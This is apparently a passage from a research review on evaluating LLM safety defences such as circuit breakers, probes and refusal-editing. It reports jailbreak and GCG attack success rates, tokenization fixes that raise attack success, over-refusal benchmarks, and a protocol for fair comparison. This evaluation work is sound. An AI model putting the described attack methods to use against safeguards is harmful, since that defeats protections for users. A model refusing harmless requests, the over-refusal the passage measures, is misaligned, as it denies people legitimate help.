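In the matched comparison on Mistral, circuit breakers had the lower average attack success rate, but the larger probe did better in two of the five settings. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 5.2% of the time against the probe and 6.8% against circuit breakers. Attacks on the input vectors succeeded 13.0% of the time against the probe and 15.7% against circuit breakers.

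Developers can easily match a probe to another method's point on the tradeoff curve because they can change the probe's threshold after training. With circuit breakers, they have to train a new model for each point, which helps explain why papers so often report only one.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which proposes editing a model's weights so that it refuses chosen kinds of request, uses a limit instead. It compares methods on 30 combinations of model and harm category, and marks a result as unusable if the model refuses more than 10% of harmless prompts. This prevents a method from scoring well by refusing everything. However, a sharp limit needs a large sample. With 250 prompts, a measured rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval from 6.9% to 14.3%, so a method just under the limit may well exceed it in use.

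RefusalBench, the biology benchmark described earlier, uses matched sets of prompts that keep the task the same and change only the biological risk. This gives more information than scoring dangerous and benign prompts separately. A model that refuses every version in a set evidently isn't using the risk to decide, while one that refuses the benign version but answers the others can't be reacting to the type of task alone. The total refusal rate was a poor measure of how well models distinguished the risk levels. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best but ranked only seventh by total refusals.

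Representation-level training needs the same kind of test. Matched questions about a virus, for example, could range from how it enters a cell to how to make it spread faster. Running them on a model before and after training would show where refusals begin and whether training moved that point.

### Shared test suites

Several groups have tried to standardise such comparisons, but each attempt covers only part of the problem. *AdversariaLLM* provides 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges. The package warns users when their settings differ from the published ones. To measure over-refusal, *AdversariaLLM* includes the safe XSTest prompts and part of OR-Bench Hard. According to its own comparison of five evaluation frameworks, it is the only one that measures over-refusal.

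The GCG attack searches for tokens directly, and some of the sequences it finds could never result from typed text. *AdversariaLLM* filters these out and fixes other errors in how programs divide text into tokens. These corrections raised the attack success rate by up to 28% with the same model, prompts and attack. If two papers run GCG with different code, their reported success rates could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to their defences.

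*AdversariaLLM* also records how many queries and how much computing an attack uses. An attack success rate is incomplete without the number of attempts, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The toolbox lists no general knowledge test such as MMLU, so users would have to add one to measure any loss of general knowledge.

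*OpenUnlearning* (2025) does similar work for unlearning. It compares eight methods on ten measures in one framework and releases the trained models, so other researchers can run new tests without repeating the training. It also evaluates the measures, which is useful because a model can score high on retention even after losing all its knowledge of virology.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* measures safety, over-refusal, task accuracy and running cost on the same models. These are the right outcomes to measure, but none of the 11 defences it tests trains representations. Adding circuit breakers, X-Boundary, RepBend and latent adversarial training would provide much of the missing comparison.

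### A minimal protocol

A fair comparison of two or more representation-level methods needs at least the following.

1. **Start from the same model.** Test the original and every trained version with the same code, chat template, system messages and decoding settings, and publish the original's scores.
2. **Use the same training data.** Give every method the same harmful and retain sets, apart from data that a method specifically requires. Keep test prompts, and prompts from the same generator, out of both sets. Test the released models as well, since retrained versions can behave differently.
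3. **Tune equally and vary the strength.** Allow each method the same number of trial runs on separate validation prompts. Then train it at four or more strengths, with three random seeds at each.
4. **Measure each cost separately.** Include ordinary requests, boundary-safe requests, general knowledge, a task with long exact output such as coding, and subjects next to the harmful set.
5. **Label answers as full, partial, refused or garbled.** Use the same judge for every model, and have people check at least 100 answers, including some from the most heavily trained models.
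6. **Compare at equal cost.** Report attack success where the methods refuse equally many boundary-safe prompts, along with the number of attempts allowed. Give paired intervals and publish the label for every prompt.

The over-refusal test should have at least about 900 prompts. With two separate samples of that size, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 8% and 12%. Using the same prompts for both models usually raises that chance.

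The training would take little compute. Three methods at four strengths with three seeds make 36 runs, which would take 12 hours on one GPU if each took 20 minutes, as circuit breakers did for Zou and colleagues. Running strong attacks on all 36 models would take much longer, so a group with limited compute could first test every model for over-refusal and capability, then attack only those it needs for the matched comparison.
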